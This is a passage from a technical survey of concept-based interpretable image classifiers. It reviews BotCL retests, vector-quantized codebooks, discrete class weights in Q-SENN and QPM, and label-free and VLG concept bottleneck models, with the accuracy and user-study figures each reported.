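With 15 concepts, BotCL covered the shapes more reliably than k-means, but its concepts were less pure. A purity of 0.744 means that a concept covers another relevant shape about once for every three times it covers its own. Completeness also favours large maps, since a concept whose map covered the entire image would have a completeness of 1 but a purity of only 0.2. ACE, the post hoc method that clusters image pieces, did worse than both on all three scores, with a completeness of 0.614 and a purity of 0.221.

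The rules may explain some of the impurity. Five of the 15 involve XOR, which a linear layer can't compute from one clean concept per shape. It can if another concept detects either shape, because 2 × (either) − first − second is 1 when exactly one shape is present and 0 when both or neither are. Such a concept lowers purity but makes the task solvable. The k-means clusters separated the shapes almost perfectly, and their low accuracy doesn't show that they were worse concepts, because no linear layer could have computed all 15 labels from clean shape detectors.

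BotCL did poorly on purity with five concepts, although there were only five shapes to find. A user therefore can't get one concept per visual element by setting the number of concepts to the number of elements.

### What people saw in the concepts

Wang and colleagues also ran a study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 20 people for each digit concept and 30 for each bird concept. Participants saw the images on which a concept was most active, with its maps, and either chose words for it from a fixed vocabulary or answered "None of them". The bird vocabulary had nine body parts, ten colours, two textures, four actions and five backgrounds. For comparison, other participants saw regions that the researchers had marked by hand to show a real concept, and random scribbles on random images.

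The study used three measures. The discovery rate is the share of answers other than "None of them". Consistency is how often two people choose the same words for a concept. Overlap is the mutual information between the answers for two concepts, and a lower value means people described the concepts differently.

| Measure | Images | Hand-marked | BotCL | Scribbles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery rate | Digits | 1.000 | 0.825 | 0.122 |
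| Discovery rate | Birds | 0.949 | 0.874 | 0.212 |
| Consistency | Digits | 0.838 | 0.581 | 0.163 |
| Consistency | Birds | 0.595 | 0.530 | 0.198 |
| Overlap | Digits | 0.071 | 0.199 | 0.438 |
| Overlap | Birds | 0.512 | 0.549 | 0.574 |

On the first two measures, BotCL's bird concepts came close to the hand-marked ones and were far better than scribbles. On overlap, they barely differed from scribbles, scoring 0.549 against 0.574, each with a standard deviation of more than 0.03. The bird result doesn't support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the concepts are distinct, but it isn't strong evidence against it either, because the measure hardly distinguishes good concepts from bad ones on this dataset. Even hand-marked concepts scored 0.512.

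For digits, the study covered only 8 of the 20 concepts because the other 12 never activated. Leaving out those 12 is reasonable when testing whether the concepts in use make sense, but a user who requested 20 concepts would have only 8 that activate.

The words people chose for birds were mostly "wing", "leg", "black" and "perching". Nearly every bird has wings and legs, so the presence of either can't separate species. If a concept called "wing" helps to classify birds, it must respond to something narrower than wings, or its activation must carry extra information such as area, but people's agreement on the name doesn't show which.

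### Comparison with attribution maps

The supplement also compares BotCL with attribution maps. Wang and colleagues combined BotCL's concept maps into a single map by weighting each one by its class weight and averaging them. They measured how much the map changed when they added slight noise to the image, and how quickly the model's confidence rose as they added pixels to a blank image, starting with those the map marked as most important.

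On birds, BotCL's map was the most stable, with a score of 0.102 against 0.155 for Grad-CAM (lower is better). On the pixel test, a later version of Grad-CAM scored slightly higher than BotCL, 0.731 against 0.718 (higher is better). ImageNet showed the same pattern. The attribution methods explained a plain ResNet while BotCL's map explained BotCL, so the difference in stability could come from the networks rather than the explanations. Averaging the concept maps also discards which concept was found where, the information that was supposed to make them better than attribution maps.

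### Retests

De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025) retrained BotCL three times on each of seven datasets in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*. The table shows percentage accuracy on five of these datasets for a plain ResNet-18, the contrastive version of BotCL and their own Learnable Concept-Based Model (LCBM).

| Dataset | Classes | Concepts | Plain network | BotCL | LCBM |
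|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 4 | 14 | 82.2 | 81.7 | 81.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 15 | 81.5 | 77.1 | 81.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 20 | 59.5 | 33.7 | 57.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 30 | 57.6 | 33.6 | 57.8 |
| CUB | 200 | 112 | 68.0 | 51.1 | 60.5 |

BotCL did well when there were more concepts than classes and badly when there were far fewer. The results on CUB don't fit this pattern. Wang and colleagues found BotCL slightly ahead of the plain network with 50 concepts, while De Santis and colleagues found it 17 points behind with 112. The backbone matters a lot, since the gap was only 3.2 points with a vision transformer. Some of the remaining difference may come from training, because BotCL has many settings to tune and a team testing a competitor's model has less reason to tune them.

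LCBM gives each concept a vector as well as a yes-or-no activation, and a small network computes the class weights from that vector. The weights therefore change from image to image, as in a self-explaining network. This lets LCBM recover most of the accuracy, but it gives up BotCL's fixed table of class weights. De Santis and colleagues showed 72 people sets of images from both models. With LCBM's concepts, people were better at spotting an image that didn't belong in a set and much better at choosing one that did.

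Cheng, Niu and colleagues (2025), a group that included one of BotCL's designers, also retested it in *Enhancing Bottleneck Concept Learning in Image Classification*. They trained BotCL on CUB with 20 concepts and found that three never activated and six others activated on only two to four images. In their user study, BotCL's discovery rate was 0.39, compared with 0.87 in the original study, and its consistency was 0.25, compared with 0.53. The discovery rate had a standard deviation of 0.45, which suggests that people recognised some concepts easily and found nothing in others. People can't recognise a concept that never activates, so the results may depend heavily on how many concepts a training run leaves unused.

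The new study's own version, E-BotCL, processes each image's features twice, randomly dropping some of them the second time, and trains the two resulting sets of concept vectors to agree. All 20 concepts then activated, and the discovery rate, which measures how often people found the concepts meaningful, rose from 0.39 to 1.00. That is higher than the 0.949 for hand-marked concepts in the original study, so scores from different groups of participants are probably not comparable. Within the new study, though, the difference is large, and accuracy hardly changed, at 72.5 per cent for BotCL and 72.6 for E-BotCL.

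*Concept-Centric Transformers*, by Hong, Park and Pavlic, also found that BotCL's results varied. When they trained it to sort CIFAR-100 photographs into 20 broad groups, its accuracy was 56.9 per cent, plus or minus 10 points across three runs, while a plain ResNet reached 83.2. Their own model restores the competition between slots and needs neither a contrastive nor a reconstruction loss. It reached 83.7 per cent on the same 200 ImageNet classes, against 83.0 for the best BotCL model, but the two used different backbones. Some of their model's concepts outline the whole bird, and one identifies hens by highlighting the background.

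### The number of concepts

Wang and colleagues listed the need to tune the number of concepts as BotCL's main limitation and suggested estimating it from the number of classes. That may not work, because *Concepts from Representations* (2026) tested a model that extracts its concepts from a pretrained network and found that accuracy nearly levelled off at 300 concepts, regardless of the number of classes. Newer slot-based models still have a similar problem. The model in *Weakly supervised concept Bottleneck Learning for Robust Two stage Object centric visual* (2026), for example, requires the user to set the maximum number of slots by hand.

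Other recent models use far longer lists. Alshami and colleagues tested five models without annotated concepts, one of which has 4,741 concepts. A longer list is less likely to omit something important, but checking thousands of concepts by looking at ten images for each is impractical.

*DDxBasis* extends BotCL to medical images by placing 12 competing slots at each of the 12 layers of a pretrained vision transformer, for 144 concepts in all. The attention selects a region, and a separate gate uses the region's appearance to determine whether the concept is present, so a faint attention map spread over the whole image doesn't add up to a high activation. The class weights can't be negative, so no concept can count against a class. On skin lesions, the model's accuracy averaged over the classes was 86.1 per cent, compared with 79.5 per cent for a retrained BotCL.

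A typical decision still depended on 15 to 27 concepts, too many to take in at a glance. *DDxBasis* therefore groups the concepts into four to six axes, each contrasting two sets of diagnoses. The axes' contributions add up to exactly the same class scores, and one to three axes account for most of a decision.

A test with a planted cue showed that grouping can make a shortcut easier to remove. The researchers drew a green dot on 90 per cent of the melanomas in the training images and on 5 per cent of the other lesions. The model learned to use the dot but spread it over 12 concepts, so removing one suspicious concept would have left most of the shortcut in place. After grouping, one end of a single axis carried 83 per cent of the dot's evidence for melanoma. Removing that axis raised accuracy from 58.1 to 78.0 per cent on test images where the dot appeared on the wrong lesions.

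## Concepts as codebook entries and discrete class weights, from 2023

BotCL's list of concepts is finite, but its patch vectors and class weights can take any value. From 2023, several groups made one or the other discrete, either by replacing a network's internal vectors with codebook entries or by limiting each class weight to two or three values.

### Replacing a vector with its nearest entry

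The usual way to train a codebook inside a deep network comes from *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017), which used it to compress and generate images, speech and video. An encoder turns an image into a grid of vectors. The model replaces each vector z with the closest codebook entry e, a step called vector quantization, and a decoder rebuilds the image from the chosen entries.

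This replacement blocks training. A tiny change in z usually leaves the choice of entry the same, so the slope is zero and the encoder gets no signal. Van den Oord and colleagues therefore copy the gradient from the decoder's input straight to the encoder's output, as if z had passed through unchanged. The training loss is

L = L_rec + ‖sg[z] − e‖² + β‖z − sg[e]‖²

where L_rec is the reconstruction loss and sg tells training to treat a quantity as a constant. The second term moves the entry towards z. The third, the commitment loss, moves z towards the entry. It also keeps the copied gradient accurate, as *Straightening Out the Straight-Through Estimator* (2023) explains, because that gradient describes the loss at e and is a good guide for z only if the two are close.

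For example, let the codebook have three entries, A = (0, 0), B = (4, 0) and C = (0, 4), and let a patch have the vector z = (3, 1). Its squared distances to the entries are 10, 2 and 18, so the decoder receives B. Suppose the reconstruction loss has a gradient of (2, 0) at B, so a smaller first coordinate would reduce that loss. The commitment loss, with β = 0.25, adds 0.5 × (z − B) = (−0.5, 0.5) to the gradient for z. With a step size of 0.1, z moves to (2.85, 0.95), and the second term moves B to (3.8, 0.2). (A real network changes the encoder's weights, which move z indirectly.) If the reconstruction gradient is strong enough to push z past the halfway line between A and B, the patch will get A next time.

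A and C didn't move, because training updates only the chosen entry. *Robust Training of Vector Quantized Bottleneck Models* (2020) traces codebook collapse, in which most entries go unused, to this rule. An entry that isn't chosen for any vector stays where it is, so it may never be chosen. Long entries make this worse. If every z has length 1 and the entries have lengths 3, 10 and 10, the shortest entry is always the nearest, even when z points directly at one of the others.

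In *Restructuring Vector Quantization with the Rotation Trick* (2024), the codebook of a video model trained with the copied gradient collapsed so far that the model used only 4 of its 1,024 entries on a batch of two videos. The model used an average of 441 when trained with a different rule for passing the gradient back.

### What a codebook adds and what it costs

When a model gives each image patch one code, a researcher can count how often each code occurs in each class without choosing a threshold for when a concept counts as present. If code 17 appears in 80 per cent of the photographs of one species and 5 per cent of those of another species, she knows which photographs to look at.

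Replacing vectors with codebook entries loses detail. In the example above, (3, 1) and (5, −1) both become B, so the decoder gets the same input for both. Van den Oord and colleagues reduced photographs of 128 by 128 pixels to a 32 by 32 grid of codes from a codebook of 512, which takes about 43 times fewer bits. The rebuilt photographs were slightly blurrier. A code also doesn't show how well a patch matches its entry. The vector (40, −30) also becomes B, even though it is far from all three entries.

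Codebook entries also have no built-in meaning. The training loss rewards entries that help rebuild the input, whether or not they correspond to anything a person would name.

### Codes inside a language model

*Codebook Features* adds codebooks to trained language models and then continues training them. Each codebook replaces a layer's activation vector with the sum of the k entries, or codes, that point in the directions most similar to it. Each code is either on or off, so codes are easier to inspect than neurons, whose weak activations may carry information that a person looking only at the strong ones would miss.

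The clearest test used number sequences from an invented machine with 100 states, each of which could lead to ten others. A small model learned codes for individual states. When a state's code was on, the machine was in that state 97.1 per cent of the time on average, compared with 70.5 per cent for the best single neuron. Replacing the codes in several layers with those for another state shifted the model's predictions almost entirely to what would follow that state. This is strong evidence that the codes represented the states, because the true states were known and changing the codes had the expected effect on the output.

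However, the model in this test had one active code per codebook, and only 63.7 per cent of the transitions it generated were valid, compared with 96.8 per cent for the original model. A version with 128 active codes reached 95.8 per cent, but explaining one of its layers would mean interpreting a sum of 128 entries.

The codes also reduced accuracy on natural text. A model with 410 million parameters predicted the next token of Wikipedia text correctly 50.5 per cent of the time. With eight codes per attention head, this fell to 46.7 per cent, about the same as an ordinary model with 160 million parameters. The codes gave some control over the output, however. Replacing all the active codes in certain heads with codes for football raised the share of generated texts that mentioned football from 7.5 to 95 per cent.

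### Codebooks for unchanged language models

A codebook can also be trained alongside a language model without altering the model. This avoids the loss of accuracy, but the explanation is post hoc because the model's predictions don't pass through the codes.

*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains a codebook to predict a model's activations at layer 12 from those at layer 8. To keep more entries in use, entries are chosen at random during training from the five nearest, with closer ones favoured. With 400 entries, usage was still only about 50 per cent. The decoder also receives the original vectors through a side connection, so the codes don't have to contain all the information used to predict layer 12.

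To test whether a code mattered, Garg and colleagues removed its direction from the vector that represents a sentence and measured how well a small classifier could still predict the label. They count lower accuracy as better. On film reviews with the model RoBERTa, accuracy fell to 7.8 per cent, against 62.7 per cent after removing a concept found by clustering. But the reviews have only two labels, so a classifier with no information about them would be right about half the time. At 7.8 per cent it is nearly always wrong, so the vector still contains the information, but the classifier predicts the opposite label. The direction clearly matters to the classifier, but the result doesn't show that the code holds all the model's information about sentiment.

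They also asked 14 people to guess the model's predictions for 19 reviews from word clouds alone. The clouds showed the words that shared a code with the review's most important word. People guessed correctly 78.2 per cent of the time, compared with 54.1 per cent for clouds made by clustering. Half of the model's predictions were wrong by design, so people couldn't do well just by guessing the true sentiment.

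A codebook resembles k-means clustering, which also assigns each vector to the nearest centre and moves the centres towards their members. Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*. Their codebook processes the data in small batches and replaces unused entries with vectors that the current entries fit badly. On 500,000 word vectors, it needed 2.5 gigabytes of memory and took nine minutes, while k-means needed 17.5 gigabytes and took seven minutes. Hierarchical clustering, an older method that compares every pair of vectors, needed 229 gigabytes for 200,000 vectors and failed on larger sets.

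The codebook's gain in quality over k-means clustering depended on the model. Yu and colleagues removed a concept's direction and measured how much the model's confidence changed. For RoBERTa, the two methods were within 0.02 of each other on all three datasets. For Llama 2, the codebook's effect was more than twice that of k-means on every dataset, although the largest change was only 0.12. For RoBERTa, at least, the codebook's main advantage is that it uses less memory.

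### Codes that people can revise

*Neural Concept Binder* (2024) learns discrete concepts for the objects in a picture. It first trains a network to rebuild images without labels. Slots separate the objects, as in slot attention, and each slot has several blocks meant to hold different properties, such as colour and shape. The method then clusters the vectors of each block and stores examples from every cluster. For each block, a new object gets the code of the nearest stored example. Because clustering happens after the network is trained, the method needs no copied gradient.

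Tests used CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes with simple shapes. At most 16 codes described each object, in place of 2,048 continuous numbers, and little information was lost. A classifier trained on 2,000 objects predicted object properties with 97.3 per cent accuracy from the codes and 98.9 per cent from the continuous numbers. With only 20 training objects, accuracy was higher from the codes, at 88.6 per cent, than from the continuous numbers, at 79.1 per cent.

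A harder test was a Sudoku in which pictures of objects replace the digits. For example, every 1 might be a yellow sphere. One misread picture can make a puzzle unsolvable. With ten example pictures per digit, a solver that used the codes completed about 50 per cent of the puzzles, while a solver that used object properties from a network trained on labels completed about 61 per cent.

Users can inspect a code by looking at its stored examples, or by swapping it into an object and having the decoder draw the result. They can also edit the stored list by merging codes with the same meaning, such as two that both mean purple, or by deleting an example that doesn't belong. Simulated human edits clearly raised the share of solved puzzles. Edits by GPT-4 helped when there were few example pictures but did harm when there were many, because GPT-4 described objects inconsistently and merged or deleted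 too much.

However, the codes don't correspond one to one with properties. A network trained to recognise scenes with a "large, gray cube" relied on five codes. A person interpreted four of them as gray (one also covered red) and one as large, so the explanation was "a large gray object", without the cube. The readings for the other two classes also left out one property each. The readings alone can't show whether the classifier ignored the missing property or the explanation missed it.

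### Prototypes from a codebook

*ProtoQuant* applies a codebook to photographs. It freezes a pretrained backbone and trains only the codebook entries, moving each towards the patch vectors assigned to it. Because the layers before the codebook aren't trained, it needs neither the copied gradient nor the commitment loss.

Nearest entries matter only in that first stage. To classify a photograph, the model compares each patch with all the entries and uses a sharp softmax to turn the similarities into probabilities. These form the concept maps. A concept's activation is the highest value in its map:

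t_j = max_m p_j(m)

where p_j(m) is the probability of entry j at patch m. A linear layer with no negative weights then computes the class scores. Because of the maximum, a faint map can't add up to a high activation as it can in BotCL. But the activations are continuous, so they can still leak information.

With a ConvNeXt-Tiny backbone, the model was 87.6 per cent accurate on CUB, compared with 88.4 for the ordinary network. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the figures were 77.9 and 80.9. The model was also more stable than ProtoPNet, the earlier network that compares patches with examples. When a benchmark altered parts of the photograph that shouldn't matter, the model's accuracy fell by 1.7 points and ProtoPNet's by 8.2, though the two used different backbones.

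The evidence that the entries represent meaningful concepts is weaker. Purity, which here measures how consistently a prototype matches the same annotated body part, was 0.47, about the same as ProtoPNet's 0.46.

Accuracy also barely changed with the size of the codebook, from 87.7 per cent with 4,000 entries to 87.4 with 128,000. The CUB training set has about 6,000 photographs, or roughly 290,000 patches at 49 each, so the larger codebook has an entry for every two or three patches. Such entries can hardly stand for general properties of birds, yet the classifier worked about as well. When the researchers kept only the ten strongest prototypes for each species, accuracy dropped to 67.2 per cent and recovered to 86.1 only after further fine-tuning.

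### When the patch vectors collapse

A model can use all its codebook entries even when the vectors matched to them vary in too few ways to distinguish concepts. *Representation Collapsing Problems in Vector Quantization* (2024) distinguishes collapse of the codebook from collapse of these vectors. In two dimensions, collapse of the vectors would put all patches on one line, for instance at (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). Only one quantity then varies, so the vectors can't show independently whether a patch is yellow and whether it is striped.

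Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Low-Rank Traps*, found this problem in concept bottleneck models, whose patch vectors shrank to a few dimensions during training. Their remedy, implicit vector quantization, uses a codebook only as a training penalty that keeps the vectors varied. A second component groups patches into concepts and lets one patch contribute to several, which would be difficult with a single code per patch. The paper reports state-of-the-art results on eight benchmarks. But the codebook no longer limits what reaches the classifier, so the design gives up the countable codes that made codebooks attractive for inspection.

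### Class weights with three values

Class weights are still hard to read when the concepts are discrete. A standard ResNet-50 has 2,048 weights for each class, or 409,600 for the 200 bird species, and each weight can be any number. BotCL uses only 50 concepts but still has 10,000 weights for the same species.

Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023), in *Q-SENN*, allow only three values: α, 0 and −α. A concept counts for a class, against it or not at all. The name refers to self-explaining networks, but here the weights are the same for every image. Training goes through these steps:

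1. Train an ordinary network and select 50 of its 2,048 features as concepts.
2. Fit a linear layer to them, and keep only the largest weights, five per class on average.
3. Replace each remaining weight with α or −α, where α is their average size. For example, weights of 0.9, −0.5 and 0.1 become 0.7, −0.7 and 0 if two are kept.
4. Fine-tune the network with this layer fixed, then repeat from the second step.

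With 50 concepts and 200 species, about 20 species have to share each concept. This sharing matters because sparse weights alone can produce concepts that each respond to only one class. PIP-Net, an earlier prototype model, uses about 12 concepts per species but 731 in total, and for some of them, 99 per cent of the activation comes from a single species.

Equal weights add to this pressure. A concept that counts for two species raises both scores by the same amount, so it can't help to separate them, and the network is more likely to learn a yes-or-no property that they share. On CUB, 80 per cent of Q-SENN's concepts had activations that fell into two clear groups with rounded weights, compared with 53 per cent when the weights could take any value. But the concepts also matched the annotated bird attributes less closely, with an alignment score of 2.2 instead of 3.1.

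On Koh and colleagues' test with swapped backgrounds, the model was 67.3 per cent accurate, against 39.4 for the ordinary network. A version without rounding reached 70.0, so rounding doesn't explain the gain. Norrenbrock and colleagues found that using fewer weights raised accuracy on this test, probably because the model then has less capacity to learn the backgrounds. They also retested a jointly trained concept bottleneck model. It reached only 36.9 per cent with a ResNet-50, so the protection that Koh and colleagues reported doesn't hold for every backbone.

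### Five concepts per class

Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *QPM*, went further and allowed only the weights 0 and 1, with exactly five 1s per class. A class's score is the sum of its five concept activations. The model chooses the 50 concepts and assigns them to classes in one optimisation, which maximises

Σ_c Σ_{j in S_c} a_cj − Σ_{j,k} r_jk + Σ_j b_j

S_c is the set of five concepts for class c, and a_cj is the correlation between concept j and that class in the training images. The second sum penalises pairs of selected concepts that are similar, and the third favours concepts that respond to a small area. No two classes may have the same five concepts. An optimisation program usually solves a slightly relaxed version of the problem in under four hours for birds and about eleven hours for ImageNet. Fine-tuning then adapts the network to the result.

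Two such descriptions are easy to compare. The model's Rottweiler and Doberman classes share four concepts, and the fifth concept of each responds to the head. The difference between their scores is therefore one head activation minus the other, whereas the same comparison with a dense layer involves 2,048 differences. In a photograph where a Doberman's head was missing, the model classified the dog as a Rottweiler, an error that a reader of the two lists could have expected.

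The table shows accuracy in per cent. All results are from the *QPM* experiments and use a ResNet-50. The method in the second row keeps about five weights per class but doesn't adapt the network to them.

| Model | Possible weights | Weights used per class | CUB | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | any number | 2,048 | 86.6 | 92.1 | 76.1 |
| Sparse layer only | any number | about 5 | 78.0 | 86.8 | 58.0 |
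| Q-SENN | −α, 0, α | 5 on average | 84.7 | 91.5 | 74.3 |
| QPM | 0, 1 | exactly 5 | 85.1 | 91.8 | 74.2 |

QPM's short descriptions reduce accuracy by 0.3 to 1.9 percentage points. Keeping about five weights per class without adapting the network reduces it by 5.3 to 18.1 points.

The fixed weights also prevent one form of leakage. In the earlier example, a soft model separated cats from dogs by small differences between their fur and tail activations. If QPM assigns fur and tail to both classes, those activations add the same amount to both scores, whatever their values. Leakage is still possible when QPM assigns a concept to only one of two classes, because the activations are continuous.

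A successor, *CHiQPM* (2025), can predict a set of related classes instead of just one, and gives a hierarchical explanation of each image.

Short lists of concepts can still be assigned to classes arbitrarily, without reflecting how similar the classes are, because there are about 2.1 million ways to choose five concepts from 50 and only 200 species to tell apart. Norrenbrock and colleagues therefore checked whether species that look alike to people also have similar lists. For the 25 most similar pairs according to the CUB attributes, QPM's class weights reflected 47.9 per cent of the annotated similarity, compared with 34.0 for the ordinary network and 23.4 for Q-SENN. For one pair, the shiny and the bronzed cowbird, the only concept that differed responded to the red eye, which also separates the two species in the annotations.

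This supports the lists as a whole more than the individual concepts. Norrenbrock and colleagues didn't measure whether each learned concept matches a single human concept, because they think some probably respond to several unrelated things and know of no easy way to detect this.

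## Concepts found in pretrained models and named with words, from 2022

A concept bottleneck model needs images with concept labels, and when a model learns its own concepts, people have to name them. Models that match images with text made it possible to avoid both problems. OpenAI trained the best known, CLIP, on captioned images. One part of CLIP turns an image into a vector, another turns a phrase into a vector of the same length, and training brings the vectors of matching pairs close together. The similarity between a photograph and the phrase "yellow head" can then replace a human annotation.

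Post-hoc CBM, an early attempt from 2022, kept a trained backbone frozen and added a concept layer and a new final layer. "Post hoc" describes only the backbone, since the new model's predictions pass through the concepts. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* that it still needed annotated pictures for its concepts unless the backbone was CLIP. Their own method works without annotated pictures on any backbone.

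### Label-free concept bottlenecks

Label-free CBM builds its concept layer in four steps:

1. The language model GPT-3 receives each class name and lists the most important features for recognising the class, the things usually seen around it and the broader categories it belongs to. For birds, only the first question is used.
2. Filters delete phrases longer than 30 characters, near-duplicates, phrases too similar to a class name, and phrases that match none of the training images well according to CLIP.
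3. A linear layer learns to compute the remaining concepts from the backbone's features, with CLIP's similarity scores as its targets.
4. A sparse linear layer learns the class weights, with 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class.

The third step compares two lists for each concept, the unit's activations over all training images and CLIP's scores for the same images. It rescales both to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, giving q and p, and maximises

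sim = (q³ · p³) / (‖q³‖ ‖p³‖)

where the cubes apply to each entry. Cubing makes the strongest matches dominate, since an image three standard deviations above average counts as 27 and an image one above counts as 1. If the similarity on held-out images stays below 0.45, the method drops the concept. The finished model no longer needs CLIP.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. The sparse network uses the same kind of final layer as Label-free CBM, but applies it to the backbone's unnamed features.

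| Dataset | Concepts | Ordinary network | Sparse network | Label-free CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 88.8 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 824 | 70.1 | 58.3 | 65.1 |
| CUB | 211 | 76.7 | 76.0 | 74.3 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 2,202 | 48.6 | 38.5 | 43.7 |
| ImageNet | 4,505 | 76.1 | 74.4 | 72.0 |

This was the first concept bottleneck model trained on all of ImageNet, and training took at most 20 hours on one graphics processor. It didn't require people to label concepts, but nobody had checked the concepts it used, and some, such as "loud music", can't be seen in a photograph.

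### Random words classify nearly as well

In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether replacing descriptive phrases with random words lowers a classifier's accuracy. They used CLIP to score bird photographs from the CUB dataset against each phrase, then trained a linear layer on the scores. With 512 phrases, each made of one to five random English words, the classifier was as accurate as with 512 attributes from GPT-3. Accuracy changed little with 256 random phrases and dropped sharply only at around 64.

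For example, suppose the backbone produces two numbers, z₁ and z₂, and the best classifier computes 3z₁ + z₂. Two meaningless concepts, c₁ = z₁ + z₂ and c₂ = z₁ − z₂, are enough to reproduce this classifier, because the final layer can undo the mixing by computing 2c₁ + c₂ = 3z₁ + z₂.

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) proved a general version in *VLG-CBM*. If a layer computes k concepts from d backbone features with random weights, the expected squared error in reproducing a linear classifier with weights w is at most

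λ (1 − k/d) ‖w‖²

where λ is the features' largest variance in any direction. The bound falls steadily as concepts are added, and the error is zero once k reaches d. For a ResNet-18, which has 512 features, 512 random concepts lose nothing. Fewer may be enough in practice. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* that if the features vary in only m independent directions, m random concepts can recover them exactly.

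Yan and colleagues responded by shortening the list. Their method learns a small set of vectors that separate the classes, then replaces each with the nearest GPT-3 attribute, as in a codebook lookup. With 32 attributes it reached 60.3 per cent accuracy on CUB, while a linear layer on the dataset's 312 human-annotated attributes reached 47.4. A short list is easier to read, but the method chooses phrases for how well they separate the species, and a phrase can separate species without describing the birds.

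### Limiting the concepts behind each decision

Srivastava and colleagues kept the long list of concepts but limited how many each decision uses. They measure this by the number of effective concepts, the average number of nonzero weights per class, and compare models with five effective concepts. The table gives accuracy in per cent at that setting. "Random" is a concept layer with untrained weights.

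| Backbone | Dataset | Random | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | CUB | 25.4 | 31.4 | 60.4 |
| CLIP | ImageNet | 18.0 | 52.9 | 59.7 |
| ResNet-18 trained on birds | CUB | 68.9 | 53.5 | 75.8 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 41.5 | 60.3 | 73.2 |

With the limit, random concepts fall well behind on ImageNet, as intended. The limit works less well in the third row, where the backbone has already learned the 200 species. There, random concepts beat Label-free CBM by 15 points and come within 7 points of VLG-CBM. The limit applies to each class separately, so the classifier can still use the five most useful of 512 random directions for each species.

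The limit is still useful because many researchers train models with dozens of weights per class but show the reader only the top five, which leaves out much of what determined the answer. When Srivastava and colleagues deleted all the other weights, 49 per cent of predictions on CUB changed for Label-free CBM and 81 per cent for LaBo, which by default uses 50 concepts per class. For VLG-CBM, which was trained with the limit, 0.12 per cent changed.

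In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) argue that the problem comes from the architecture. If the concept layer and the final layer are both linear, they combine into a single linear layer, and the model can behave as if the concepts weren't there. Such a model was more than 85 per cent accurate on 100 ImageNet classes with concepts taken from an article on Roman law, and did as well with strings of random letters. When they added a nonlinear step to the part that computes the concepts, nonsense concepts lowered accuracy by roughly 25 percentage points. Accuracy with nonsense concepts was still far above the 1 per cent expected from guessing, so the step makes accuracy more sensitive to the choice of concepts, but accuracy still doesn't show whether the concepts are meaningful.

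### Are the automatic labels right?

VLG-CBM also gets its labels from a different source, Grounding DINO, which detects objects described in words. The detector searches each training image for the concepts and draws a box around each one it finds. VLG-CBM drops concepts that the detector never finds, which removes most of those that can't be seen in an image. It also trains on crops of the boxes, so that a concept's unit learns from the concept without its surroundings.

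For a photograph of a given species, the detector searches only for the concepts that the language model listed for that species. If "yellow head" is on the list for species A but not for species B, a yellow-headed bird of species B gets the label "absent". The labels therefore leak information about the species, as the majority-vote labels of Koh and colleagues did.

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) compared automatic labels with human ones in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* To keep the comparison fair, they gave every model the human annotators' list of concepts. On CUB, Grounding DINO had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.90, while CLIP had 0.53 and 0.58. On computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes, CLIP's precision was 0.32 and Grounding DINO's was 0.18, even though the concepts are very simple. Debole and colleagues suspect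 that such pictures are too unlike the models' training data.

Poor concepts often did not make the class predictions worse. On photographs of celebrities, models had to predict gender from 39 other attributes. Label-free CBM scored 0.99 on gender and 0.41 on the concepts, while a model trained on human annotations scored 0.95 and 0.75. The concept score is an AUC, for which 0.5 normally means chance, so the low values are odd and the ranking of the models is more reliable than the numbers. On CUB, Label-free CBM predicted the species better than VLG-CBM, although its concepts scored 0.25 and VLG-CBM's scored 0.79.

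Schmalwasser and colleagues looked for the reason using artificial images of single objects, each with a known shape, colour and texture. After training a model, they replaced its final layer with the correct rule for turning true concepts into the 36 classes. If the units represent the concepts they are named after, the correct rule should work about as well as the learned layer. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

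| Source of the concept labels | Concepts | Classes, learned layer | Classes, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| CLIP | 56 | 99 | 54 |
| DINOv3, another vision model | 58 | 100 | 78 |
| Grounding DINO | 85 | 100 | 4 |

None of the failures was visible with the learned layer. The correct rule did barely better than guessing when applied to Grounding DINO's concept labels, even though the labels were 85 per cent accurate. Their accuracy is probably high because most concepts are absent from any one image and the detector rarely marked one as present.

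The first row shows that wrong labels aren't fatal in themselves. Random mistakes cancel out during training, and what matters is whether they go along with something the backbone can detect. In symbols, a concept unit trained on automatic labels c̃ is as good as one trained on the true labels c if the average of

(c̃ − c) × f

over the images is zero for every backbone feature f. Suppose the labelling model reports a boat whenever it sees water. Its error is then positive exactly where the water feature is high, the average isn't zero, and the "boat" unit learns to respond to water. Flipping labels at random produces no such link.

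The table overstates the danger for VLG-CBM on ordinary photographs, because Grounding DINO learned from natural images and the images tested here are geometric shapes on a white background. But a user with unusual images, such as medical scans, could have the same problem, and the accuracy would not reveal it. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* likewise treats labels from CLIP as noisy and often available for only some of the images.

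### Finding directions first and naming them later

Asking a language model for concepts assumes that the backbone has learned to detect them. The opposite order avoids this assumption by first finding what the backbone represents and then looking for words. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an internal vector z as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

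z ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + a_m d_m

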